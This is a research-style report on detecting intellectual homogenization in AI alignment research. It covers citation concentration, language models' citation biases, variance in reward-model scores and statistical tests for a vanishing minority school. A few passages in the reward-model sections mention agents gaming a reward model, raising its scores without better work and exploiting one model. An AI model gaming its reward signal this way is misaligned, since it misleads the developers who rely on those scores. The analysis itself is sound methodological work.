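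The Herfindahl index is the sum of the works' squared citation shares. If ten works each receive a tenth of the citations, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one work receives half and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)², or about 0.28. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of works, which drops from 10 in the first case to 3.6 in the second. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.4.

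Uncited papers affect these measures very differently. Suppose ten works share all citations equally, and then 90 uncited works appear. The Herfindahl index stays at 0.10, because a share of zero adds nothing. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.9, and the share of citations going to the top 10% of works rises from 10% to 100%. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can cite them, so the Gini coefficient and the top 10% share could rise sharply while people go on citing exactly what they cited before.

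The Herfindahl index can also be misleadingly low, because a paper normally lists each reference only once. If every paper in a field cites the same five works, each gets a fifth of the citations and the index is only 0.20. With forty works, it is 0.025. An analyst should therefore also check how much the reference lists overlap.

### What language models prefer to cite

Language models favor works that are already highly cited when they suggest references. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, gave GPT-4 the opening sections of 166 machine learning papers with the citations blanked out and asked it to suggest references. About 64% of the suggested works existed. The median citation count of these works was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references, and the gap remained after the researchers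 controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

A larger study found the same tendency across the sciences and humanities. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. More than 60% of the suggested works that existed were among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, over twice the rate for the references chosen by humans.

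In both studies, the models had to suggest references from memory, and they probably recall famous papers best. Only 43% of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a real work, and suggestions of obscure papers may have been less likely to match. The researchers therefore compared the matched suggestions for each paper with an equal number of its most-cited human references, and the models' choices still had more citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar preference in ten newer models. Their real references had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields. That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, since human authors also favor well-known papers.

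Research agents can now search the literature, so their choice among the papers they find matters more. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated this choice using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 randomly drawn papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

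If the models had chosen at random, the most-cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. It received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. The Herfindahl index was 0.0120 to 0.0157, compared with 0.0091 for random choice. This is equivalent to spreading the citations evenly over 64 to 83 papers instead of 110.

The models also tended to choose the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and it was only a little higher for models from the same company. Using all eleven models equally removed just 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists, and the best mixture left more than half of it. The models favored papers about core methods over papers about applications. When the researchers reworded every title and abstract, the preferences of the one model they retested hardly changed, so those preferences depended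 on the content rather than on familiar phrases.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were close to random. The top tenth of papers got 18.9% of the experts' citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice on those tasks and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply prefer papers that any competent reader would find more relevant. However, one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and choices can also look random because the papers seemed equally suitable or the expert took little care. In pilot runs without the limit of ten references, the models cited most of the papers they were shown, and their citations showed no detectable concentration.

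### One reading list for every agent

Agents that share a reading list could concentrate their citations even if they have no preference for famous papers. In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 experiment, four "librarian" agents searched the literature before the research agents began work on a fault, and wrote a survey that every research agent could read. Each entry was a short guide to reproducing a method, with its main idea, its training objective and a step-by-step recipe. The research agents could also search the web themselves and add entries. Every paper describing a method had to cite at least five works.

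Suppose such a survey covers 40 works, and agents write 150 papers that each cite five of them. Even if the citations are spread evenly, the effective number of works is only 40, and writing 1,500 papers would not raise it. If every paper cites one standard work and the other four citations are spread evenly, the effective number falls to about 18. Such a standard work is quite plausible, since the sycophancy methods relied heavily on one published technique.

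The volume of AI-written papers adds to the problem. The experiment produced 1,601 method papers, which at five references each makes at least 8,005 references. If laboratories published collections like this, the reading habits of a few agents could affect citation counts more than those of a small human field. An analyst could give each project the same total weight, however many papers it produced, and report human-written and AI-written papers separately.

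The shared survey may still have been useful. In a test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the literature review and 20.7% without it. Removing internet access had no detectable effect, perhaps because the survey or the agents' training already covered what they needed. But each figure comes from a single run. In a separate test of the agents' shared forum, the run with the forum scored 23.3%. If that run and the 29.4% run used the same setup, chance can shift the score by about six points, which is most of the survey's apparent benefit.

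A shared reading list can save agents from rediscovering known methods, but it can also narrow their work by steering them towards the methods it describes. To measure the narrowing, researchers could give all agents the same literature survey, give each agent a different one, or give them none, then compare reference lists and methods over several runs of each setup.

### Growth, early luck and useful tools

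Citations were concentrating long before language models could write papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9% at 50,000, and 16.7% at 100,000. The list of most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the top 50 papers was about 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those publishing 100,000.

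Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on famous works, and that new ideas arriving too quickly crowd one another out. That would reduce variety, but AI need not be the cause. The shift toward famous works also isn't just due to newcomers learning different habits. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that when the field grew tenfold, a citation by the same author became about two percentage points more likely to go to a top 1% paper.

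Citations can also become more concentrated as a collection grows, even if no one's behavior changes. In a second experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues added 120 model-written papers after each round, growing the collection from 120 papers to 1,440. The number of citations per round stayed at about 1,200, so the average fell from ten per paper to less than one, and which papers got two or three depended increasingly on chance. When citations were chosen at random, the share going to the most-cited tenth of papers rose from 15.6% to 29.1%.

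For the eight models in this experiment, that share rose from 24–30% in the first round to 31–40% in the last. Its excess over random choice shrank from about 9–15 percentage points to 2–11, so the rise is not evidence of growing concentration.

Early luck can also produce large differences in citations between equally good works. This happens when works gain new citations in proportion to those they already have, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price called cumulative advantage (also known as preferential attachment). Suppose two works start with one citation each, and every new paper cites one of them with a probability equal to that work's share of the citations so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so the leading work ends up with three-quarters of the citations on average.

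Researchers who disagree about most things can still cite the same benchmark or tool. Chen and colleagues scored the methods for each fault on three to five fixed benchmarks, so papers on the same fault had good reason to cite the same benchmark papers. A dominant tool can even broaden a field. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Researchers who use AlphaFold's predictions have reason to cite it, so citations could concentrate on one work while topics spread out.

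Three corrections remove much of this distortion. As with topic diversity, analysts can compare equal-sized samples from each year. They can count only the citations a paper receives in, say, its first two years, so that older papers don't benefit from having had more time. They can also compare the result with a simulation in which the field grows as it did but citation preferences don't change. Random choice is too low a baseline because human citation was never random, so the simulation should reproduce the preferential attachment the field showed before agents wrote its papers. Analysts should also repeat the calculation without benchmarks, datasets and software.

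### Works and schools

None of these corrections shows whether one school of thought is taking over. Suppose ten works receive equal shares of a field's citations, which gives a Herfindahl index of 0.10. If five schools wrote two works each, the index over schools is 0.20. If one school wrote nine and another wrote the tenth, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, although the index over works is still 0.10. The index over works can also rise while the index over schools stays the same, if each school settles on a single classic of its own and keeps its share of citations.

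The share of citations that cross between schools is also worth tracking, because it indicates whether the schools still read one another. This share depends on the schools' sizes. If two schools publish equally many papers, and authors cite without regard to school, half of all citations will cross. If one school publishes 90% of the papers, only 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18% will. The analyst should therefore divide the observed share by the expected one. If the observed share falls from 20% to 7.2% while the schools go from an even split to 90 to 10, the ratio is 0.4 both times, so the change in sizes accounts for the whole drop.

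Citations in each direction should be measured separately. In the 90 to 10 case, the larger school is expected to give 10% of its references to the smaller one. Suppose it gives only 1%, while the smaller school still gives 90% of its references to the larger. Then 9.9% of all citations cross between the schools. That is more than half the expected 18%, even though the larger school has almost stopped citing the smaller. Even a figure close to the expected one doesn't prove engagement, since an author may cite a rival only to dismiss it, and an agent can easily add a few rivals to fill out a list of related work.

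### Do citations move first?

In the largest study of AI use and scientific breadth, papers that used AI had more concentrated citations and covered a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. The Gini coefficient of citations was 0.754 for these papers and 0.690 for the rest. The researchers measured breadth as the distance from a sample's center to its farthest paper, and in repeated samples of 1,000 papers of each kind, it was 4.63% smaller for those that used AI. A single outlier could strongly affect this measure, but the entropy of topics was also lower.

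This comparison doesn't show whether citations concentrate before a field narrows, because it contrasts two kinds of paper instead of following one field over time. It also doesn't establish that AI caused either difference, since Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Most of their study period predates language models, and they excluded computer science, the field closest to alignment.

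Chu and Evans come closer to answering the question of timing, but they don't settle it either. Among fields of the same age, those publishing ten times as many papers had more stable citation rankings, a difference about equal to the effect of 15 years of maturing. However, Chu and Evans can't rule out that a small field explores several approaches, settles on a fruitful one and grows as a result. The concentration would then come before the growth, and it might reflect justified agreement.

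Quantitative studies of AI safety have mostly examined things other than citation concentration. Juric, Sandic and Brcic's *AI safety* (2020) documented the field's rapid growth from 2015. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom, and avoids citations on the grounds that they are a noisier sign of intellectual influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to record research practices in a sample of alignment papers from four areas: learning from human feedback, safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) and robustness. A citation index limited to these areas would miss much of the work of the theory-first and conceptual schools.

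Whether citations concentrate before or after a field narrows probably depends on how analysts count them. Citations received accumulate slowly because other researchers must read a paper, then write and publish their own, and a two-year counting window adds two years. Chu and Evans estimate that in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually became one of the top 0.1% most cited typically took nine years to get there. Many studies could have converged on its approach by then.

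A new paper's reference list appears with the paper, so citations should change at about the same time as topics and methods. That makes them a useful cross-check but gives little extra warning. Records of what researchers and agents read before choosing a project could give earlier warning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the shared survey existed before any agent had proposed a method, so an observer could have checked then which schools it left out. Human reading leaves fewer records, but citations might still show an early sign if the larger school stops citing the smaller one while it still has plenty of members. Researchers could test this by checking whether, in fields that have already narrowed, citations between schools fell before the variety of topics did.

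## What does shrinking variance in reward-model scores mean?

Developers who train agents on predicted ratings already score every output, so tracking the spread of those scores takes almost no extra work. A narrowing spread might mean that the work has become uniform, or that the reward model no longer distinguishes good work from bad. The spread also depends on the raters, and can narrow because they disagree more or widen because they have become more alike. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and image generators rather than research.

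### How preferences become scores

Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs and a record of which one each rater preferred. For research ideas, Xin and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where P is the chance that a rater prefers A to B, and d is A's score minus B's.

If q is the share of raters who preferred A, training adjusts the scores to minimize the average over all pairs of

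loss = −[q · ln P + (1 − q) · ln(1 − P)]

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when P equals q, which happens when

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

If nine in ten raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If six in ten prefer A, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A real model fits thousands of pairs at once, so it approximates these values.

Only differences between scores carry information. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of the predictions. The gap between average scores on two different research questions may therefore be arbitrary, so an analyst should compare outputs that answer the same question.

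When every rater prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the score difference d grows, so no finite d is best. Developers can add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution, or stop training early. The spread of scores then depends on those choices as well as on the raters.

The variance also depends on how developers handle split votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on chatbot responses that several people had compared. On pairs where the raters agreed, a model trained on majority votes gave its favored response a 79% chance of winning on average, while a model trained on every individual vote gave its favored response 67%. These chances correspond to score differences of about 1.3 and 0.7, so training on individual votes nearly halved the gap. Majority votes also hide growing disagreement, because a 90/10 split and a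 60/40 split both become "A is better".

### Four different variances

"The variance of reward-model scores" can refer to four quantities:

- **Across new outputs.** One reward model scores many new outputs that answer the same question. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs.
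- **Across a probe set.** Successive versions of a reward model score the same fixed collection of outputs.
- **Across reward models.** Several models trained on the same kind of ratings score one output.
- **Across raters.** A model predicts how different raters would score one output.

Variance across reward models and disagreement among raters can move in opposite directions. Suppose 10,000 raters split 60/40 over a pair of papers. With that much data, every retrained model would score the papers about 0.4 apart, so the variance across models would be close to zero even though the raters were divided.

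### On a probe set, smaller differences can mean more disagreement

Suppose a probe set has only two outputs, a benchmark study and a proof. At first, nine in ten raters prefer the benchmark study, so the scores are 2.2 apart and their variance is 1.2. A few years later, only six in ten prefer it, so the scores are 0.4 apart and their variance is 0.04, a fall of 97%. Someone tracking the variance might report that the field was converging, when the raters had gone from near-consensus to an almost even split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent disagreement only as smaller score differences.

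Losing a school of thought has the opposite effect. Suppose raters from the measurement school always prefer the benchmark study, and theory-first raters always prefer the proof.

| Measurement : theory-first | Score difference |
|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0 |
| 70 : 30 | 0.8 |
| 90 : 10 | 2.2 |
| 99 : 1 | 4.6 |
| 100 : 0 | no finite value |

The scores spread further apart as the minority leaves the panel. Anyone watching only for shrinking variance would miss this kind of homogenization, and might think the wider spread meant the reward model was getting better at recognizing quality.

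A small difference in scores is also ambiguous, because the proof and the benchmark study score equally if half the panel loves each one, or if nobody cares and everyone picks at random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an item beats another one. The ranking therefore doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters think the benchmark study is one point better, and 30% think the proof is five points better. The average rating favors the proof by 0.8 points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1), but the comparisons favor the benchmark study by 70 to 30. Keeping the original ratings as well as the comparisons preserves the strength of each preference.

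### Why scores of new outputs bunch together

Reward-model scores don't always bunch together when agents produce near-copies of one another's work, even though similar work should get similar scores. In *HPSv3++* (2026), the trend depended on the reward model. As training made an image generator's pictures more alike, the standard deviation of an older model's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of a newer model's scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The newer model had been trained partly to push scores apart, so its wider spread doesn't prove that its scores reflected real differences in quality.

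Scores can also bunch because the outputs are unfamiliar to the reward model. The older model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.53 on pictures from a generator in its training data, but 2.79 on pictures from one that wasn't. After further training that covered the second generator, the standard deviation for its pictures doubled to 5.63, while the other barely changed. If research scores behave similarly, an increase in original work could shrink the variance just as an increase in repetitive work would.

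Variance can also shrink because the work has uniformly improved. If last year's plans for alignment experiments scored between −2 and 2, and this year's all score between 1.5 and 2, the agents may have stopped writing bad plans. The higher average is only weak evidence of this, because agents trained on a reward model can learn to raise its scores without doing better work. Gu and colleagues trained three idea generators, each on the taste of a different language model. The average predicted score rose most, by 1.13 points, for the generator trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's taste. Yet Haiku preferred that generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in only 57% of comparisons, the lowest of the three. The generator trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's taste gained half as many points and won 61%. The two measures use different starting points, so they needn't match exactly, but a rise in predicted scores is a poor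 guide to how much a rater will like the result.

Finally, the reward model may be saturated, able to separate bad work from decent work but not decent from excellent. Xin and colleagues found that existing evaluators of research ideas do poorly at the second distinction. Analysts could test for saturation by asking people to rank a sample of the new outputs. If people agree on an order that the reward model doesn't reproduce, the model is missing differences in quality between the outputs.

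### What low variance does to training

Low variance across new outputs also slows agents' learning. Razin and colleagues prove that under a standard training method, the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance drops to an eighth of what it was, that minimum time doubles. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because its scores can still be close together.

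They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating scores from a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward in place of human judgment. Five other reward models, rescaled for a fair comparison, had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and made many ranking errors. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but its variance was only 0.11. The language model improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. Both correlations are rough because they come from a handful of reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the true reward can eventually start to fall as the language model exploits the reward model's errors.

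The same reward model can give scores with high variance to one language model's outputs and scores with low variance to another's. If a laboratory replaces its agents, the variance could therefore jump even if the raters and the reward model stay the same.

Depending on the training method, a saturated reward model can still push agents towards a single approach, even though it barely distinguishes between their outputs. Some methods, including the one Gu and colleagues used, standardize the scores within each group of outputs. If a group has only two outputs, scores of 3.00 and 3.02 then have the same effect on training as scores of 1 and 5. The agent therefore keeps learning at full strength from differences that may be noise or a small bias that the raters share.

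### When several reward models agree

Developers began combining reward models into ensembles, hoping that the models would make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models for each of several tasks and sizes, varying only the random seeds. They used five seeds for pretraining, in which a model learns general language, and five for fine-tuning on ratings. On familiar data, the models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

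The reward models differed much more on outputs that someone had selected or trained to score well. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, and they overrated the same outputs. Disagreement also grew as a language model was trained against one of the reward models. Variance across reward models therefore tends to rise when agents produce outputs of kinds that the ratings don't cover, and low variance is reassuring only if the models could have disagreed.

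Ensembles in this study reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. For instance, chatbots trained on helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and every member of the ensemble gave those answers high scores.

In a more striking example, Xin and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of research ideas, each with one written by a human and one by an AI, and two experts chose the better idea in each pair. All eight general-purpose reward models agreed with the experts less than half the time, with accuracies from 8% to 41%. ArmoRM, the stand-in for human judgment in Razin and colleagues' experiments, scored 16%. An average over these eight models would have looked reliable but usually been wrong.

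Their own reward models agreed with the experts on 98% and 100% of the same pairs. But the models' training data included artificial pairs of human-written and AI-written ideas, so the models may partly have learned to recognize whether a human or an AI wrote an idea. A model that did this could give all AI-written work similarly low scores, which alone would shrink the variance across new outputs.

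Separate laboratories may also end up with similar reward models because public reviews and citation counts are the cheapest large source of research ratings. If the laboratories all train on data from the same conferences, their models will agree more, whether or not alignment researchers agree more with each other.

### Models that represent disagreement

Since an ensemble mainly shows what the data leave uncertain, researchers have built other models to represent differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a model predict a range of scores for each output, described by a mean and a variance. They then calculated

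r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

The r² has the same form as the intraclass correlation, but it uses predicted scores. The model was trained separately on ratings of chatbot responses for helpfulness, on ratings for harmlessness, and on both together without being told which was which. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture shows that the model's predictions reflected the different standards people were judging by. A second version of the model, which assigned probabilities to a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order was the same, but the values differed so much that anyone tracking r² over time would have to use the same version throughout.

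Such models detect contested cases better than ordinary reward models do. Zhang and colleagues found that modeling the range of scores added 16 percentage points to the chance that a model would rank a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. They also found that more than three-quarters of people's disagreements about chatbot responses involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so treating these disagreements as random error would discard real differences in taste.

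The variance predicted by the mean-and-variance approach would be an unreliable indicator. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the scores. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the predicted variance could fall merely because the scale changed.

They solve this with two anchors, fixed thresholds that each output either reaches or doesn't. Suppose "acceptable" is set at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of raters call a paper at least acceptable, 16% call it excellent, and opinions follow a bell curve, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the shares later become 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation has doubled to 1. Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from other reward models and from AI judges. A research field would do better to ask people, and would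 have to check that the meaning of "excellent" hadn't changed over the years.

A bell curve also poorly describes two opposed schools, whose scores would form two separate peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can represent such shapes. It predicted separate peaks for 55.5% of chatbot responses whose helpfulness ratings from people differed by at least two points, and for 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. But it also predicted them for 37.6% of responses on which people nearly agreed. With that many false positives, a single prediction is weak evidence of disagreement, although a change in the average over many outputs might still be informative.

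None of these methods shows who disagrees with whom. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models so that the share of models favoring each output matches the share of raters favoring it. They note that infinitely many combinations of raters could produce the same shares. If a panel splits evenly between benchmark studies and proofs, and again between control papers and conceptual ones, the same people might be on the same side both times, or the two splits might be unrelated. Distinguishing these cases requires records that identify the raters.

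Halpern and colleagues also show that developers can remove reward models with extreme preferences while keeping the match fairly close. Removing them is sensible when an extreme preference might favor harmful behavior, but it would be a mistake when trying to detect homogenization, because a small school that rejects the majority's standards could look like such an outlier.

When the records do identify raters, developers can model each one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few basic scoring functions and represents each rater as a weighted combination of them. An analyst could use this model to calculate the variance of the raters' predicted scores for each output in a probe set, even if some of them hadn't scored it.

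### A procedure that separates the explanations

No single variance can show whether a field is homogenizing, but a laboratory could rule out many of the alternatives with four steps:

1. **Freeze a probe set.** For each of many research questions, collect several outputs of varying quality, with work from every school, and keep them out of all training data.
2. **Compare versions on it.** At each measurement, have the old and new reward models score the probe set, and have people from every school compare the outputs afresh. Convert score differences into predicted preferences, then set these and the rankings beside the people's choices.
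3. **Retrain with several seeds.** Use different base models too, if possible. Also train the new kind of model on the old ratings, to see how much of the change comes from the training method.
4. **Fit one model per school.** Test how well each school's model predicts the other schools' choices.

Suppose all the score differences halve while the ranking stays the same, so that a typical predicted preference falls from 90% to 75%. If the raters now split 75/25, they disagree more than before, but if they still split 90/10, the cause is in the training. If the ranking changes while the spread stays the same, the raters' taste may have shifted, and the variance would not show it.

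Before adopting a new reward model, a laboratory can also check which kinds of work it would encourage. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses per prompt from the current language model, scoring them with both the old and new reward models, and calculating how the change in score varies with a feature of the response, such as its length. For research plans, the feature could be whether a plan includes a proof. If plans with proofs consistently score lower under the new reward model than under the old one, training on the new one is likely to make such plans rarer.

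The fourth step can follow the design of Gu and colleagues' experiment, which used individual raters instead of schools. They tested each rater's reward model on every other rater's choices. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped when they predicted a rater's choices with another rater's model instead of the rater's own.

| Pair of raters | Loss on the first rater's choices | Loss on the second rater's choices |
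|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| First and second PhD researchers | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and second PhD researcher | 31.7 | 34.2 |

The two language models from rival companies were almost interchangeable, and the two people were fairly similar, but Haiku and the second researcher had very different tastes. The human–AI gap is partly an artifact, because the language models followed a detailed scoring scheme and their reward models also saw a literature review. If someone repeated the measurement every year under fixed conditions, shrinking losses would suggest that tastes were becoming more similar.

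Losses can also shrink because a rater becomes less consistent, which makes even the rater's own model less accurate, so an analyst should report that accuracy too. Small changes mean little because the estimates are imprecise. In one comparison of two language models' preferences, the gap was about nine points, plus or minus about 3.5. All the reward models also started from the same base model, whose built-in tendencies could make two schools look more alike than they are.

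Nobody appears to have published a time series of score variance for research ratings. Xin and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every six months, but with new items they could not tell a change in the reward models from a change in the ideas unless they also kept an old release fixed. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports that its judge also works on papers from later years, but that result concerns accuracy, not the spread of scores. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises developers to track score distributions and to record every change in rubrics and normalization along with the model. Any time series of score variance would need those records.

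The closest published example is *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which tracks two reward models across successive versions of a chatbot designed to be engaging. At version 12 the models' assessments diverged sharply, which the developers took as a warning that the chatbot was exploiting one of them. The warning sign was growing variance across reward models, and in some systems variance also rises near a tipping point, so a monitor that reacted only to shrinking variance would miss both signals.

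Alignment researchers could begin a series with existing ratings. Gu and colleagues trained each reward model on one rater's scores for 1,600 ideas. Emery Cooper has rated 1,445 conceptual arguments, which could be enough to train a first model of one conceptual researcher's taste. Each of the other schools would need at least one person willing to do a similar amount of rating and to repeat part of it every year.

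## When does the absence of a minority school from submissions become evidence?

Modeling each school's taste takes raters and plenty of training data, but anyone with a list of submissions can count the papers from a small school. If the count falls to zero, the school may be disappearing. However, small schools often have no submissions just by chance, and a school can also go missing for reasons unrelated to homogenization. The most useful methods for judging a long absence come from ecology, where researchers have to decide whether a species unseen for years is extinct.

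### When a zero is surprising

If a school normally supplies a share s of submissions, the chance that a batch of n contains none of its work is

(1 − s)^n

If a school accounts for 5% of submissions, a batch of 20 will include none from that school 36% of the time, so its absence means very little. With a batch of 60, this happens only about 5% of the time.

The formula also shows how large the school's share could still be when none of the submissions come from it. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for s gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − s) is close to −s when s is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 60 submissions comes from the school, the 95% upper limit on its share is about 5%, and if none of 300 does, the limit is about 1%. A batch of 60 with none from the school is therefore only just enough to cast doubt on a 5% share. It can't distinguish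 a school that has disappeared from one that still supplies 2% of submissions, because at that share 30% of such batches would contain none of the school's work.

Checking every quarter also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 60 submissions a quarter, a school that keeps its 5% share has a 43% chance of at least one quarter with no papers within three years. The formula also holds only if papers arrive independently. If the school submits all twelve of its yearly papers for one conference deadline, it will have none in the other three quarters of every year.

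### Solow's test

An analyst can also compare a silence with the school's own record. In 1993 Andrew Solow, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, proposed a test for species that may be extinct. Its simplest version, as Smith and Solow (2011) give it in *Missing and presumed lost*, is

p = (t / T)^n

where n is the number of sightings, t is the time of the last one and T is the length of the whole record. If the rate of sightings is constant, each one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so p is the chance that all n of them fall before time t.

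Suppose a school made eight submissions over twelve quarters, the last of them in quarter nine. If its submission rate were constant, the chance of a gap this long after the last submission would be (9/12)^8, or about 10%. If nothing more has arrived by quarter fourteen, the chance falls to (9/14)^8, or about 3%.

That 3% is the probability that an active school would be silent, not the probability that a silent school is still active. If five of 100 schools with records like this one have stopped, all five will be silent, but so will about three of the 95 active ones. About three of the eight silent schools would therefore still be active.

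The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. Smith and Solow apply the test to the Caribbean monk seal, whose modern record consists of sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They measure time from the first sighting and leave it out of the count, which gives (37/96)^4, or 0.022, by 2011. But the gaps between sightings grow as a population dwindles, even before it dies out, and the same is true of a school that slowly loses members. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) therefore lets the sighting rate fall exponentially. That version gives 0.17 for the seal, which is no longer strong evidence of extinction, although Smith and Solow see no sign in the record that sightings were declining before 1952.

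Allowing for a declining submission rate also changes the conclusion about the school. Suppose its eight submissions came in quarters 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. By quarter 14, the declining-rate test gives a 34% probability of a silence this long, compared with 3% if the rate is assumed constant. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the probability never drops below 29%. A fast enough decline can explain any silence, so the test can't distinguish a school that has stopped submitting from one that has almost stopped.

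For detecting homogenization, a school's decline matters more than exactly when it disappears. In this example, the school made five submissions in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. This isn't conclusive, since a constant rate would put at least five of the eight in the first year about 9% of the time. But it is a reason to ask the school's members what is happening while some remain.

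Later methods relax the assumptions in other ways. Smith and Solow describe one that uses only the most recent sightings and needs no model of the earlier rate, but it requires a long record. (It would give 0.072 for the seal, but the seal's record is too short.) *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records* allows populations to grow as well as shrink. The review *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* describes a model that accounts for changes in how hard people searched. For a research venue, the closest equivalent to a change in search effort is a change in how many papers it receives.

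### The same output in a larger flow

A school that supplies 30 of 300 submissions has a 10% share. If it later supplies 30 of 3,000, its share falls to 1% even though it produces as much work as before. Submissions to ICLR more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so a school with steady output there would have lost over half its share.

The number of papers from a minority school, together with how many people wrote them, indicates whether the school can still do its work and train newcomers. The school's share of all papers indicates how often everyone else comes across that work. If someone draws 20 papers at random for experts to rate, the chance of drawing none from the school rises from 12% to 82% when its share falls from 10% to 1%. A reward model trained on ratings that include none of the school's papers would probably learn nothing about how to judge its work, even if the school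 were publishing as many papers as before.

Solow's test can measure time in quarters or in submissions. Suppose the venue in the example received 900 submissions in the first nine quarters and 1,100 in the next five. Using submissions gives (900/2,000)^8, or about 0.2%, compared with 3% using quarters. The lower figure is strong evidence against a constant share, but a small school in a fast-growing field might lose share because it isn't growing. An analyst should report both figures and, as with citations, count AI-written papers separately.

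### How theory lost ground in alignment research

One large shift between schools has already happened in alignment research. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, recall that much of the early work took place on two online forums and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical and conceptual research. Far more alignment research now happens at machine learning conferences and inside AI companies, and it leans heavily towards near-term problems that experiments can address. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, who organize a venue for theoretical work, think the shift happened partly for good reasons, because today's models can guide theory and allow very useful tests.

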